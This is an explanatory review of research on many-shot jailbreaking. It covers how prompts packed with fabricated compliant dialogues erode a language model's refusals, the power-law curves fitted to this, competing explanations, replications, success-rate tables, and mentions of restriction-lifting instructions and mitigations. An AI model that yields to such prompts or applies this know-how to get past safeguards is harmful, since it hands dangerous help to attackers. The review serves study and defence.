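# Why many-shot jailbreaking scales as a power law with the number of examples

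## What many-shot jailbreaking is and how it is measured

Many-shot jailbreaking gets an AI language model to drop its safety behaviour by filling a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with requests it ought to refuse. The model usually still refuses after a handful of examples but tends to comply after dozens or hundreds. Researchers at Anthropic publicly described the technique in April 2024. They also reported that the model's resistance falls smoothly as the number of examples grows, approximately following a power law. Why it follows this pattern is an open question.

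### Long prompts and learning from examples

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Anthropic's public disclosure, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports that a typical window at the start of 2023 held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By the time it was published, some models had windows of a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels. Hundreds of sample dialogues can fit ahead of a question only if the window is much longer than an essay.

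Those dialogues matter because of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task or pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). In an example from *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next English word without being instructed to. Each example question and answer placed before the real question is called a shot.

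Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it using supervised training on sample conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It changes the model's weights, so its effects persist across conversations, whereas anything the model learns in context lasts only as long as the prompt.

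A harmless example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose a model has been trained to be polite, and its prompt opens with an invented conversation in which the "assistant" answers each ordinary question about guitars or cookery with an insult. The model will probably answer the next question politely after one or two such exchanges, but after two hundred it is likely to continue the pattern with another insult. For *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the research paper behind Anthropic's disclosure, Anil, Durmus and colleagues ran a version of this test with 568 innocuous questions written by people. Many-shot jailbreaking itself has the same structure, with harmful requests in place of the questions and compliance in place of the insults.

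### From a few shots to hundreds

Jailbreaking with examples in the prompt predates long context windows. In May 2023, *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* listed "few-shot hacking" among the known types of jailbreak. That October, in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues proposed an "In-Context Attack" that uses a small set of harmful examples, and a corresponding defence that uses examples of refusal.

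Anthropic's researchers increased the number of examples, or shots, into the hundreds. The company briefed other AI developers in advance and published on 2 April 2024 because it thought the attack was simple enough for others to find soon. The paper by Anil and colleagues appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. It showed that the attack worked on models from several companies and plotted how the results changed with the number of shots.

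### Two ways to measure the effect

The simpler measure is the success rate, the share of sampled responses that a judge, usually another language model, classifies as harmful. Anil and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 2.0 as the judge, prompted with about a dozen hand-labelled examples, and it agreed with human labels on roughly 98% of 2,000 test responses.

Success rates are easy to interpret, but they miss changes when harmful replies are very rare. Suppose a few extra shots raise the chance of a harmful reply from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Anil and colleagues used 512 questions for each category of harmful request, and a test of that size will very probably record no successes either before or after this hundredfold increase.

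So researchers who want the shape of the curve use the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. They fix a particular harmful answer in advance and compute the probability that the model gives to exactly that text. The NLL is minus the logarithm of this probability, and a lower value means a likelier answer. With natural logarithms, one in a million is an NLL of 13.8 and one in ten thousand is 9.2, so the change that sampling missed is now plain to see. Anil and colleagues average over many questions and many selections of examples:

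NLL(n) = E[ −log P(a* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q*) ]

Here q₁ to qₙ are the example questions, a₁ to aₙ are their answers, q* is the real question, a* is the fixed harmful answer, and E is the average. The measurement also takes little compute, because a model processing a prompt with a hundred shots assigns a probability to every token. A single pass therefore gives the NLL of the first answer with no shots before it, of the second with one shot before it, and so on.

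However, NLL is only a proxy for what people care about, as Ackerman and Panickssery note. It measures the probability of one wording of one answer, and a model might comply in different words. Part of a fall in NLL may also reflect the model matching the style and length of the examples rather than becoming more willing to comply. The scale also varies between studies. Anil and colleagues add up the NLL over all the tokens of an answer, which gives values in the hundreds for long answers, while Ackerman and Panickssery plot the average per token. Finally, the method requires access to the model's probabilities, which were not available for Google DeepMind's models, so Anil and colleagues left those models out of their comparison.

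### What a power law looks like

The NLL follows a power law in the number of shots n, given by C·n^(−α) + K. The exponent α sets how steeply the curve falls, and researchers interpret it as the speed of in-context learning. K is the floor that the NLL approaches as n grows. This floor is probably above zero when answers are long, because even a model that always complied would seldom produce one exact wording. C largely determines the height of the curve at few shots, called the intercept. A higher intercept means that the model resists more at the start.

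The numbers in this table are invented. Both power laws have an exponent of 0.5, but only the second has a floor, which is 10. The exponential halves with every three additional shots. The logistic curve is S-shaped and falls from near 100 to near zero, with its midpoint at 32 shots.

| Shots | Power law, no floor | Power law, floor of 10 | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
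| 4 | 50 | 55 | 50 | 97 |
| 16 | 25 | 32.5 | 3.1 | 88 |
| 64 | 12.5 | 21.3 | 0.00005 | 1.8 |
| 256 | 6.3 | 15.6 | below 10⁻²³ | below 10⁻¹⁰ |

Under the power law without a floor, each halving takes four times as many shots as the one before. Under the exponential, every halving takes three shots, so the curve quickly falls toward zero. No one could distinguish the two curves from measurements at one and four shots alone.

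The difference is visible on log-log axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the steps from 1 to 4 and from 64 to 256 are the same width. The power law without a floor becomes a straight line with slope −0.5. Adding the floor makes the line bend and level off on the right. The exponential curves downward more and more steeply (it would be straight if only the NLL axis were logarithmic). The logistic stays nearly flat at first and then falls steeply like the exponential.

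The literature also uses two related curves. The bounded power law, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, is flat when n is well below the constant n_c and becomes an ordinary power law when n is well above it. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the second, a logistic whose input is the logarithm of the number of shots. It can be confused with the logistic in the table, whose input is the number of shots itself. Apart from any added constant, the logistic in log shots is flat at one end and a power law at the other, so a good fit for it is not evidence against power-law behaviour.

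### Attention heads, induction heads and task vectors

Several of the proposed explanations refer to parts of the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Its attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head scores the tokens up to that point, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and passes along the weighted average of the information those tokens carry. The result is close to a copy of one earlier token's information if nearly all the weight falls on that token, and the mean of a hundred contributions if the weight is spread evenly over a hundred shots.

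An induction head finds an earlier point in the text that resembles the current one and copies what came next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B], meaning that if B followed A earlier, the head predicts B after the next A. This requires two attention heads in different layers. The first marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The second uses those marks to find a token that came after an earlier A, and raises the probability of that token. Olsson and colleagues suggested that looser versions, which also match items that are similar but not identical, might account for most in-context learning. Their evidence was causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones.

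A task vector is an internal activation, a list of numbers computed partway through the model, that summarises the task shown by the examples and steers the answer. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", took the activation at the last arrow, and inserted it into a run on a new question with no examples. The model kept around 80–90% of its usual in-context accuracy, compared with 10–20% without the vector, though only on simple tasks with one-token answers. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) traced similar vectors to particular attention heads, which attend most strongly to the answers in the examples. These function-vector heads now look more important than induction heads for learning from a few examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter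 for In-Context Learning?*, disabled each kind of head in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models.

### The question and the proposed answers

Why does the NLL of a harmful answer fall as a power of the number of shots, rather than along some other curve? As late as May 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that the mechanism of the attack "remains unexplained". They propose that reading the examples acts like a brief round of harmful fine-tuning. This idea is more relevant to why adding shots helps the attack than to why the improvement follows a particular curve. Three other explanations address the shape of the curve.

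The first explanation is that attention copies from the n examples or averages over them, and the arithmetic of this process produces the power law. Anil and colleagues sketch toy models of this kind.

On the second account, each shot is evidence that a different mode of behavior applies. The model starts with a prior, the weight it gives to "this assistant complies" before seeing any examples, and the examples update that weight to a posterior. Wei and colleagues used an early version with one safe and one harmful mode, and Arora and colleagues derived a curve for the general case. In the simplest recent version, from *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), each shot adds about the same amount to the log-odds of the harmful mode. The probability of the harmful mode is then a logistic function of the number of shots,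 which is not a power law, so this account needs a further step to explain one.

The third answer is that the power law comes from averaging over many prompts, each of which may follow some other curve on its own. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed how this can happen when an attacker makes repeated attempts at each request. Every prompt follows an exponential, but a few prompts that are very hard to jailbreak make the average follow a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that with a finite set of prompts, the average eventually becomes exponential too, because the single hardest prompt dominates it. Both papers count attempts, not shots, so applying the idea to many-shot jailbreaking requires a separate argument.

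All of these are often accompanied by a separate claim that in-context learning overrides safety training. Ackerman and Panickssery state it in nearly those words, and Anthropic's disclosure describes the attack in the same way. This claim is about which influence is stronger when there are enough examples, and it would be equally true if resistance fell along a logistic curve or vanished suddenly at the hundredth shot. Anthropic also reported that performance on harmless tasks, where there is no refusal to overcome, improves along the same kind of power law, so the conflict with safety training is very unlikely to explain the curve's general form. Safety training could still affect where the curve starts or how fast it falls, but the published experiments disagree about this.

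## The measured curves

Most of the evidence about the shape of the curve comes from a single paper. Anil and colleagues measured five models from 2023: Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B. They ran most experiments on Claude 2.0 and compared all five models on only one kind of test. Llama 2's curve stops early because the model could take in only 4,096 tokens.

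The researchers used three kinds of test. The first consists of requests that break AI companies' usage policies, in four categories: violence and hatred, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The second consists of yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, where the "harmful" answer is the one that displays the trait. The third is the insult test described earlier, in which the questions are innocent and an insulting reply counts as harmful.

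The number of shots needed varied widely between tests. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 shots, and more than 90% of the time after 256. By around 128 shots, all five models gave the harmful answer to the psychopathy questions almost every time. Harmful responses to the policy-breaking requests were harder to elicit. This table shows the percentage of Claude 2.0's responses to those requests that the judge classified as harmful.

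| Category | 1 shot | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.17 | 5.86 | 18.36 | 36.72 | 51.17 | 72.66 |
| Discrimination | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.95 | 8.20 | 33.20 | 64.45 | 67.58 |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 11.72 | 31.25 | 39.84 | 57.42 |
| Violence and hatred | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 3.91 | 13.67 | 28.91 | 39.06 |

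The attack rarely works with eight shots or fewer. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/256, so each is probably a count out of 256 responses, although Anil and colleagues report using 512 questions per category. If so, the 0.39% for deception at one shot is a single harmful response. The success rate for deception rises to 18.4% at 32 shots, 51.2% at 128 and 72.7% at 205. The rates were still rising at the longest prompts, which ran to almost 70,000 tokens. These rows show no apparent threshold at which the success rate suddenly jumps.

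### From success rates to a slope

The deception row roughly illustrates what a power law would mean. If minus the natural logarithm of the success rate followed a power law with no floor, its log-log slope would be the same between every pair of neighbouring points. From 8 to 16 shots, this quantity falls from 4.45 to 2.84, so the slope is ln(2.84/4.45) / ln(16/8), or −0.65.

| Shots | Success rate | −ln(success rate) | Slope from the row above |
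|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.17% | 4.45 | |
| 16 | 5.86% | 2.84 | −0.65 |
| 32 | 18.36% | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| 64 | 36.72% | 1.00 | −0.76 |
| 128 | 51.17% | 0.67 | −0.58 |
| 205 | 72.66% | 0.32 | −1.57 |

Four of the slopes are around −0.7, and the last is about twice as steep. Much of this unevenness is probably noise. The rate at 8 shots seems to be based on three harmful responses, and one more or one fewer would have changed the first slope to −0.55 or −0.77. The step from 128 to 205 shots is short on a logarithmic scale, so a small error at either end changes the slope a lot. The discrimination row shows the opposite pattern, with slopes of −1.33 from 64 to 128 shots and −0.24 from 128 to 205.

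However, the slope of about −0.7 is not an estimate of the exponent in Anil and colleagues' paper, because they fit a different quantity. Their NLL is computed for one exact text, whereas a success is any harmful answer, in any words. They also take the logarithm for each question before averaging, whereas a success rate is already an average over questions when its logarithm is taken. Suppose a model complies with one question 90% of the time and with another 0.01% of the time. The success rate is 45%, and its negative logarithm is 0.80. Averaging the two questions' negative logarithms instead gives 4.66, almost all of it from the question that the model nearly always refuses.

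### The fitted law

Anil and colleagues report that the average NLL on all three kinds of test fits a power law with a floor, C·n^(−α) + K. On the psychopathy questions, where they compared the five models, the curves become straight on log-log axes only after enough shots. On the policy-breaking requests, the four categories have similar exponents despite their very different content.

The NLL behaves differently for long and short answers. For the policy-breaking requests, whose answers can run to several paragraphs, it lies between roughly 400 and 560 from 1 to 64 shots. A fall from 500 to 400 makes that exact answer e^100 (about 10^43) times more likely, though it looks modest on a plot. Even a curve that fell from 560 at 1 shot to 400 at 64 shots would have an average log-log slope of only about −0.08. The exponent α could still be larger than 0.08, because a high floor flattens the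 curve.

For the yes-or-no questions, the NLL falls by several factors of ten and approaches zero. When a probability p is close to one, −ln p is approximately 1 − p, so an NLL of 0.01 means about a 1% chance that the model gives some other answer. With many examples, the power law for these questions therefore describes how the remaining chance of a safe answer shrinks, while for long answers it describes how an extremely improbable wording becomes less improbable. An explanation of the power law has to work in both cases.

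The curves also look smoother than independent measurements would. Anil and colleagues shuffled their question-answer pairs into a list and slid a window along it, one pair at a time, so that each prompt shared all but one of its pairs with the next. They therefore scored mostly the same answers at different numbers of shots. This reduces scatter but introduces a bias that disappears as the data grow. Errors at neighbouring points also tend to go in the same direction. The paper has no error bars, because the researchers preferred to use their compute on more datasets. The agreement between points and line is thus weaker evidence for the exact form than it appears, though it leaves little doubt that the NLL falls steadily.

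### What the exponent and the intercept mean in practice

Suppose the floor K is zero and an attacker needs to bring the NLL down to some level L. Rearranging the power law gives the number of shots required:

n = (C/L)^(1/α)

Doubling C multiplies the shots needed by 2^(1/α), which is a factor of 4 when α is 0.5 and 2^10, or about 1,000, when α is 0.1.

The difference matters because context windows are finite. The paper's 205-shot prompts used about 340 tokens per shot. If an attack took 200 shots of that length and the developer doubled C, the attacker would need 800 shots at an exponent of 0.5, or about 270,000 tokens, which fits easily in a million-token window. At an exponent of 0.1, the attacker would need about 200,000 shots, or 70 million tokens, which is far too many for that window.

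Changing the exponent has a larger effect when the attack already takes many shots. Halving α squares the number of shots, so an attack that took 100 shots would take 10,000. Anil and colleagues write that the number of shots grows exponentially with the intercept. This is correct if the intercept is the height of the line on a logarithmic axis, where each additional unit of ln C multiplies the shots by e^(1/α). The number of shots grows as a power of C itself, C^(1/α).

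A floor K above zero changes the formula to n = (C/(L − K))^(1/α). Doubling C has the same effect as before, but no number of shots can bring the NLL down to K or below. Anil and colleagues therefore argue that an effective defence should either reduce the exponent or raise the floor, since raising the intercept alone only increases the number of shots the attack needs.

### What moves each parameter

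On the insult test, Anil and colleagues swapped the labels that mark who is speaking, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These format changes shifted the curves' intercepts up or down substantially, but the slopes stayed about the same. The new formats seemed, if anything, to help the attack, which the researchers suggest is because safety training had used the standard labels. If so, some of the model's resistance at few shots depends on recognising a familiar format, but the rate at which it learns from further examples does not.

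The exponent appears to depend on model size. Anil and colleagues tested several sizes of Claude 2.0 model, labeled only from "tiny" to "huge", and fit a power law to each. On many tasks the larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer shots to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. In the public disclosure, they connect this to the tendency of larger models to be better at in-context learning in general, at least on some tasks.

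An appendix to the paper complicates this result. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues fit a formula in which the number of shots n and the number of parameters N contribute separate terms:

NLL(n, N) = Cₙ·(1 + n/n_c)^(−αₙ) + C_N·(1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The term containing N replaces the floor K, so a larger model has a lower floor and the same exponent. This formula fit well on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It did not seem to hold on the psychopathy questions.

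A lower floor and a larger exponent are hard to tell apart over a limited range of shots. In the invented table in the previous section, the curve with a floor of 10 has an exponent of 0.5, but its slope between 64 and 256 shots is only −0.22. Lowering the floor would make that stretch steeper without changing the exponent. So it is unclear how general the link between model size and exponent is, although larger models seem to have been more susceptible on many of the tests.

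The choice of topics can decide whether the attack works at all. Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 questions from the deception category after showing it examples from other categories. Examples from the discrimination category alone failed, but a mixture from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. When they repeated the mixed test with each of the four categories as the target, success was usually somewhat lower than with matching examples but still rose with the number of shots. So the model can generalise from varied examples to a kind of request that is not in the prompt, but it seems unable to do so from narrow examples.

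Later work did not find the same advantage for variety. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared mixed and single-topic examples on Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models. The mixed set was not consistently better, and success rates followed similar patterns whatever the topic. They suggest that the source of the examples may explain the disagreement, since they used existing public datasets while Anil and colleagues generated new examples with a model. Kim, Lee and colleagues also used one set of 50 requests throughout and did not exclude the final question's topic from the examples.

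### Harmless tasks

To test whether this pattern was specific to jailbreaking, Anil and colleagues measured the NLL of the correct answer on six ordinary question-answering datasets. In each case the NLL fell approximately as a power law in the number of shots. The datasets were TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, LogiQA (logical reasoning about a passage), Winogrande (which noun a pronoun refers to), and CommonsenseQA and CREAK (both everyday knowledge).

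Anil and colleagues ran these tests on the base model behind Claude 2.0, before Anthropic fine-tuned it as an assistant, so safety training cannot have shaped the curves. The result also fits earlier work they cite by Xiong and colleagues, which showed that a model's average error in predicting the next token falls as a power law in the amount of preceding text.

The similarity is good evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is a case of in-context learning, as Anil and colleagues propose, but weaker evidence for a shared mechanism. Many different processes produce curves that are roughly straight on log-log axes over a hundredfold range, and the paper does not show that the same parts of the model are responsible. Also, if the NLL of almost any text falls as the prompt gets longer, part of the fall for a harmful answer may have little to do with its being harmful. Kim and colleagues make a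 similar point when they argue for measuring success rates instead.

### Replications

A separate group within the same team repeated the attack on HarmBench, a public benchmark for comparing jailbreaks on harmful requests. The group wrote its own code and judged the responses with GPT-4, which agreed with the benchmark's own labels 91% of the time. On 200 requests to Claude 2.0, the attack succeeded 31% of the time with 128 shots. The best of the other attacks compared, an automated method called PAIR, succeeded 2% of the time. The success rate rose with the number of shots. Examples from the same category as the final question also helped, mostly when there were few examples.

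This replication makes it unlikely that the original success rates were an artefact of one team's questions, code or judge. However, it involved the same company and model. It also measured only success rates, so it supports the claim that more shots make the attack stronger but does not test the power law.

Ackerman and Panickssery measured the NLL on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using up to 48 shots and 100 target questions from each of four datasets. They report replicating the power law, but Panickssery also co-wrote the original paper, so the replication is only partly independent. The range of shots is also short, and they fit a straight line on log-log axes with no floor. On the insult questions, the slope was close to zero but clearly negative, at −0.013 ± 0.001.

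### Later models

No public research paper or system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model) seems to include a power-law curve for any model released in 2025 or 2026. The success rates from Claude 2.0 and its contemporaries are best read as historical results. It is unknown whether current models follow the same law, and with what exponent.

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues reported attack success rates for four models at 32 to 256 shots. Qwen2.5-7B rose steadily from 22.0% to 39.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were more resistant, but their rates also rose, reaching 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 shots. Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 63.5%, at 64 shots according to the paper's text but at 32 according to its main table. The same table lists GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 10% with 32 shots, but one point per model is not enough to show a curve. The attack thus seems to have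 still worked on models from 2024 and 2025, though it was much weaker on some of them.

Success does not always increase with more shots. Kim and colleagues tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, usually with an added instruction that told the model its restrictions no longer applied. Success peaked early, at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then declined and rose again near the maximum length. With an ordinary instruction to be helpful, only the final rise was prominent. When they filled the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples, success depended mainly on prompt length and much less on the number of examples.

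Kim and colleagues' results also raise doubts about what the examples contribute. In the instruction-tuned Llama models, long runs of harmless questions and answers raised the success rate at least as much as harmful ones did. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, harmful examples increased harmful answers and harmless examples had little effect, as in-context learning would predict. Long prompts may therefore weaken the safety behaviour of some tuned models independently of imitation. Anil and colleagues did not separate this effect from imitation, since their prompts got longer with every shot. But Kim and colleagues tracked success rates in these experiments, so their results do not show that harmless text would reproduce the NLL curve.

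On Llama-3.1-8B, Kim and colleagues found that the NLL of harmful answers fell consistently as shots were added, while the success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. This is possible because a harmful answer can become many times more likely and still be much less likely than a refusal. A clean power law in the NLL therefore does not by itself show that a model is close to complying with harmful requests.

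Chen and colleagues found the same model highly vulnerable, as did Ackerman and Panickssery. The three groups used different requests, prompts and judges, any of which could account for the gap. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the judge alone can matter. For attacks that use languages with little training data, the average success rate was 96.0% when a program searched the responses for keywords and 2.7% when a language model graded them. Combining success rates from several papers into one curve would therefore be a mistake.

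Repeating the 2023 experiments would also not be enough to measure a curve for a current commercial system. When Anthropic announced the attack, it said it had already added mitigations to its systems. The announcement, by Anil and colleagues, describes methods that classify or modify a prompt before the model receives it. One of them reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test. We can infer little about the underlying model from a low success rate on a product with such protections.

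Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, add another variable, the amount of reasoning. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted a variety of attacks better when given more computation for reasoning. In many cases, with important exceptions, the share of successful attempts tended towards zero. To measure a many-shot curve for such a model, researchers would have to hold the amount of reasoning fixed. The NLL would also be harder to define, because the probability of a particular answer depends on the reasoning that comes before it. Computing it would require averaging over many possible chains of reasoning.

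## How firmly the data single out a power law

The measurements are strong evidence that the NLL of a harmful answer falls smoothly as the number of shots grows. They are weaker evidence for a power law, because several other formulas also give curves that fall smoothly and then level off. How well a test distinguishes these formulas depends largely on how far the NLL falls during the test.

### Short answers and long answers

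The yes-or-no personality questions give the best evidence. In Anil and colleagues' plots, the NLL on these questions falls by several powers of ten, enough to rule out some alternatives. An exponential would keep bending downwards on log-log axes, whereas the plotted curves become straight. A formula that subtracts a fixed amount from the NLL each time the number of shots doubles would eventually make it negative, which is impossible because no probability exceeds one.

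The curves become straight only after enough shots. If the straight part runs from 8 shots to the end of the test at 128, it covers a sixteenfold range, and whoever fits the line has to choose its starting point from the same data.

The curves for long harmful answers are much less informative, because all four lie between about 560 and 400, and many formulas give nearly the same line over such a narrow range. The three invented curves below all start at 560 and reach 400 at 64 shots.

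| Shots | Power law, no floor | Power law, floor of 300 | Fixed drop per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| 4 | 501 | 489 | 507 |
| 16 | 448 | 437 | 453 |
| 64 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 256 | 358 | 373 | 347 |

Up to 64 shots, the three curves never differ by more than 19, or about 4%. Yet the first two are power laws with exponents of 0.08 and 0.23, and the third is not a power law. Telling them apart would take measurements accurate to within 2 or 3%, and the original paper has no error bars.

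Outsiders also cannot refit most of the original curves, because Anil and colleagues used proprietary models and data for most of their experiments. The psychopathy questions are an exception. They come from a public dataset, and anyone can download Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, so an independent group could repeat those experiments and compare how well different formulas fit.

### What a fall in NLL measures

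Long answers have another problem. The chance that a model writes one exact harmful answer is the chance that it complies at all, multiplied by the chance that it chooses those words if it complies. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

NLL = −log P(comply) − log P(these words | comply)

Only the first term measures willingness, and it can fall by only a limited amount. Going from a one-in-a-million chance of complying to near certainty lowers it by 13.8. In the deception category, the attack's success rate on Claude 2.0 rose from 0.39% at 1 shot to 36.7% at 64. For a question with those probabilities of compliance, the first term would fall by 4.5.

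If a rising chance of compliance were the only cause of a fall of 50, that chance would have to start below one in 10²¹. It may start that low for some questions, but this is hard to believe for a typical one. Most of a fall that large probably comes from the second term, as the model picks up the length, layout and tone of the answers from the examples. The same kind of model wrote both the examples and the target answers, so they share a style.

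Ackerman and Panickssery's results show how far the two terms can diverge. On their insult test, two AI judges found 42% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies inappropriate after 4 shots and 96–97% after 48. Over the same range, the fitted line for the NLL per token fell by about a tenth at most. The NLL changed so little because the decision to insult someone is a small part of the probability of a whole insulting reply.

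The NLL can also change for reasons unrelated to the examples. Anil and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Raising it to 1.3 lowered the NLL of the insulting answers somewhat.

One-word answers largely avoid this problem, since a yes or no leaves almost no choice of wording. The strongest evidence for a power law therefore comes from personality questionnaires, the tests least like a request for dangerous help.

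### The bounded and joint laws

In an appendix, Anil and colleagues report that the bounded power law, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, describes some data more precisely than the plain power law. On the psychopathy questions, it fit an older family of models well even at few shots. It also stays finite at zero shots, where the plain formula gives an infinite NLL.

The bounded law has one more adjustable constant, n_c, and Anil and colleagues acknowledge that this alone might explain the better fit. The constant also makes the slope vary with the number of shots. When the floor is zero, the slope on log-log axes at n shots is −α·n/(n + n_c). If n_c is 16, the slope's magnitude is half of α at 16 shots and 80% of α at 64. A plain power law fitted to such data would give a different exponent for each range of shots.

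The same appendix gives a joint law in shots and model size, in which size changes only the floor. This is hard to reconcile with the main text's finding that larger models have larger exponents.

The same data could suggest that two models learn at different rates or at the same rate, depending on whether the fitted curve includes a floor. In an invented example, two models follow 100·(1 + n/4)^(−0.5) plus a floor, where n is the number of shots and the floor is 40 for the small model and 5 for the large one. Between 8 and 128 shots, the average slope on log-log axes is −0.19 for the small model and −0.37 for the large one. Someone who fitted straight lines would conclude that the large model learns about twice as fast, although the two exponents are identical.

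Both findings might be right for their own data, since they come from different families of models. On the psychopathy questions, where the joint law seems to fail, the NLL approaches zero, so the floors can differ only slightly. Fitting both formulas to the same models and tests would help settle whether model size changes the exponent.

### Measured fit errors

Arora and colleagues made the most direct comparison of formulas, testing the power law, the bounded power law, a logistic function of the logarithm of the number of shots, and a Bayesian law in which each example shifts weight between possible tasks. They scored each one by its root-mean-square error divided by the average observed value, so 0.05 means a typical error of 5% of the average.

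They first trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic text from five random processes, then measured how well the models learned each process from examples. They fitted each formula to the whole curve, and separately to only the first part to see how well it predicted the rest. Finally, they fitted whole curves for seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The 10% column below averages results over models of five depths.

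| Formula | Synthetic, whole curve | Synthetic, predicted from first 5% | Synthetic, predicted from first 10% | Seven real models, whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.0415 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.0572 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic in log shots | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.0611 | 0.1599 |
| Bayesian law | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.0439 | 0.1628 |

The formulas fit whole synthetic curves almost equally well. The Bayesian law predicts best from the first 5% of the curve, but the plain power law does slightly better from the first 10%. The bounded law does worst from the first 5%, probably because its extra constant can't be estimated reliably from so few points.

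The power law has the largest average error on the real models, but most of the differences between the formulas are not statistically significant. The gap between the logistic and the Bayesian law is an exception. The averages also depend heavily on the most relevant of the six datasets, a set of many-shot jailbreaks built from HarmBench. Every formula has an average error above 0.6 on that dataset, compared with about 0.07 on the other five.

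Much of the ranking depends on a single curve. For Gemma 7B on the jailbreak set, the error is 0.63 for the power law and 0.42 for the Bayesian law. Without that curve, both laws have an average error of 0.156 across the remaining 41, and the other two formulas average 0.153.

Arora and colleagues also computed these errors on probabilities, but the power law describes the NLL. Suppose the true NLL is 0.001 and a formula predicts 0.01. The prediction is wrong by a factor of ten, but the corresponding probabilities, 0.999 and 0.990, differ by only 0.009. The comparison therefore hardly tests the low-NLL part of the curve, where the data from the personality questions best support the power law.

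Arora and colleagues argue that formulas which level off at both ends fit real models better, but the differences are too small to support their conclusion that Anil and colleagues' toy models cannot capture the real mechanism. Arora and colleagues are more cautious about their own theory, and say they cannot claim that language models are Bayesian learners because other formulas fit equally well.

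*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* fits an S-shaped curve to success rates for in-context jailbreaks under some combinations of conditions, including the number of harmful examples and their share of the prompt. The curve accurately predicted success rates under combinations held out of the fit, which is better evidence than a good fit to data already seen. But the curve describes success rates, and a rate that climbs from near zero to near one will look roughly S-shaped under many theories, including some in which the NLL follows a power law.

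S-shaped curves are also hard to tell apart. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, tracked how AI agents' scores on 134 long tasks improved with time. Four S-shaped formulas fit the scores with errors between 0.390 and 0.404 points on a 100-point scale. The team preferred one, a logistic in log time, partly because their theory predicted it.

### How averaging can make a power law

The published curves average over many prompts, and an average can have a shape that none of its parts has. Suppose that the NLL for prompt i falls exponentially, at its own rate rᵢ:

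NLLᵢ(n) = C·e^(−rᵢ·n)

Some prompts have a high rate and give way quickly, while others hold out for a long time. Suppose also that the rates follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities that vary widely. Its density, with shape α and a second constant n_c, is

f(r) = n_c^α · r^(α−1) · e^(−n_c·r) / Γ(α)

where Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability one. To average over prompts, multiply each exponential by the density of its rate and integrate:

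average NLL(n) = C · n_c^α / Γ(α) · ∫₀^∞ r^(α−1) · e^(−(n_c + n)·r) dr

The integral equals Γ(α) / (n_c + n)^α, which is the standard result for a gamma distribution with n_c + n in place of n_c. The Γ(α) cancels, leaving

average NLL(n) = C · (n_c / (n_c + n))^α = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α)

This average is exactly the bounded power law with no floor, and giving every prompt the same floor K adds K to it. No individual prompt follows a power law. The exponent describes how the prompts differ, especially how many have rates close to zero.

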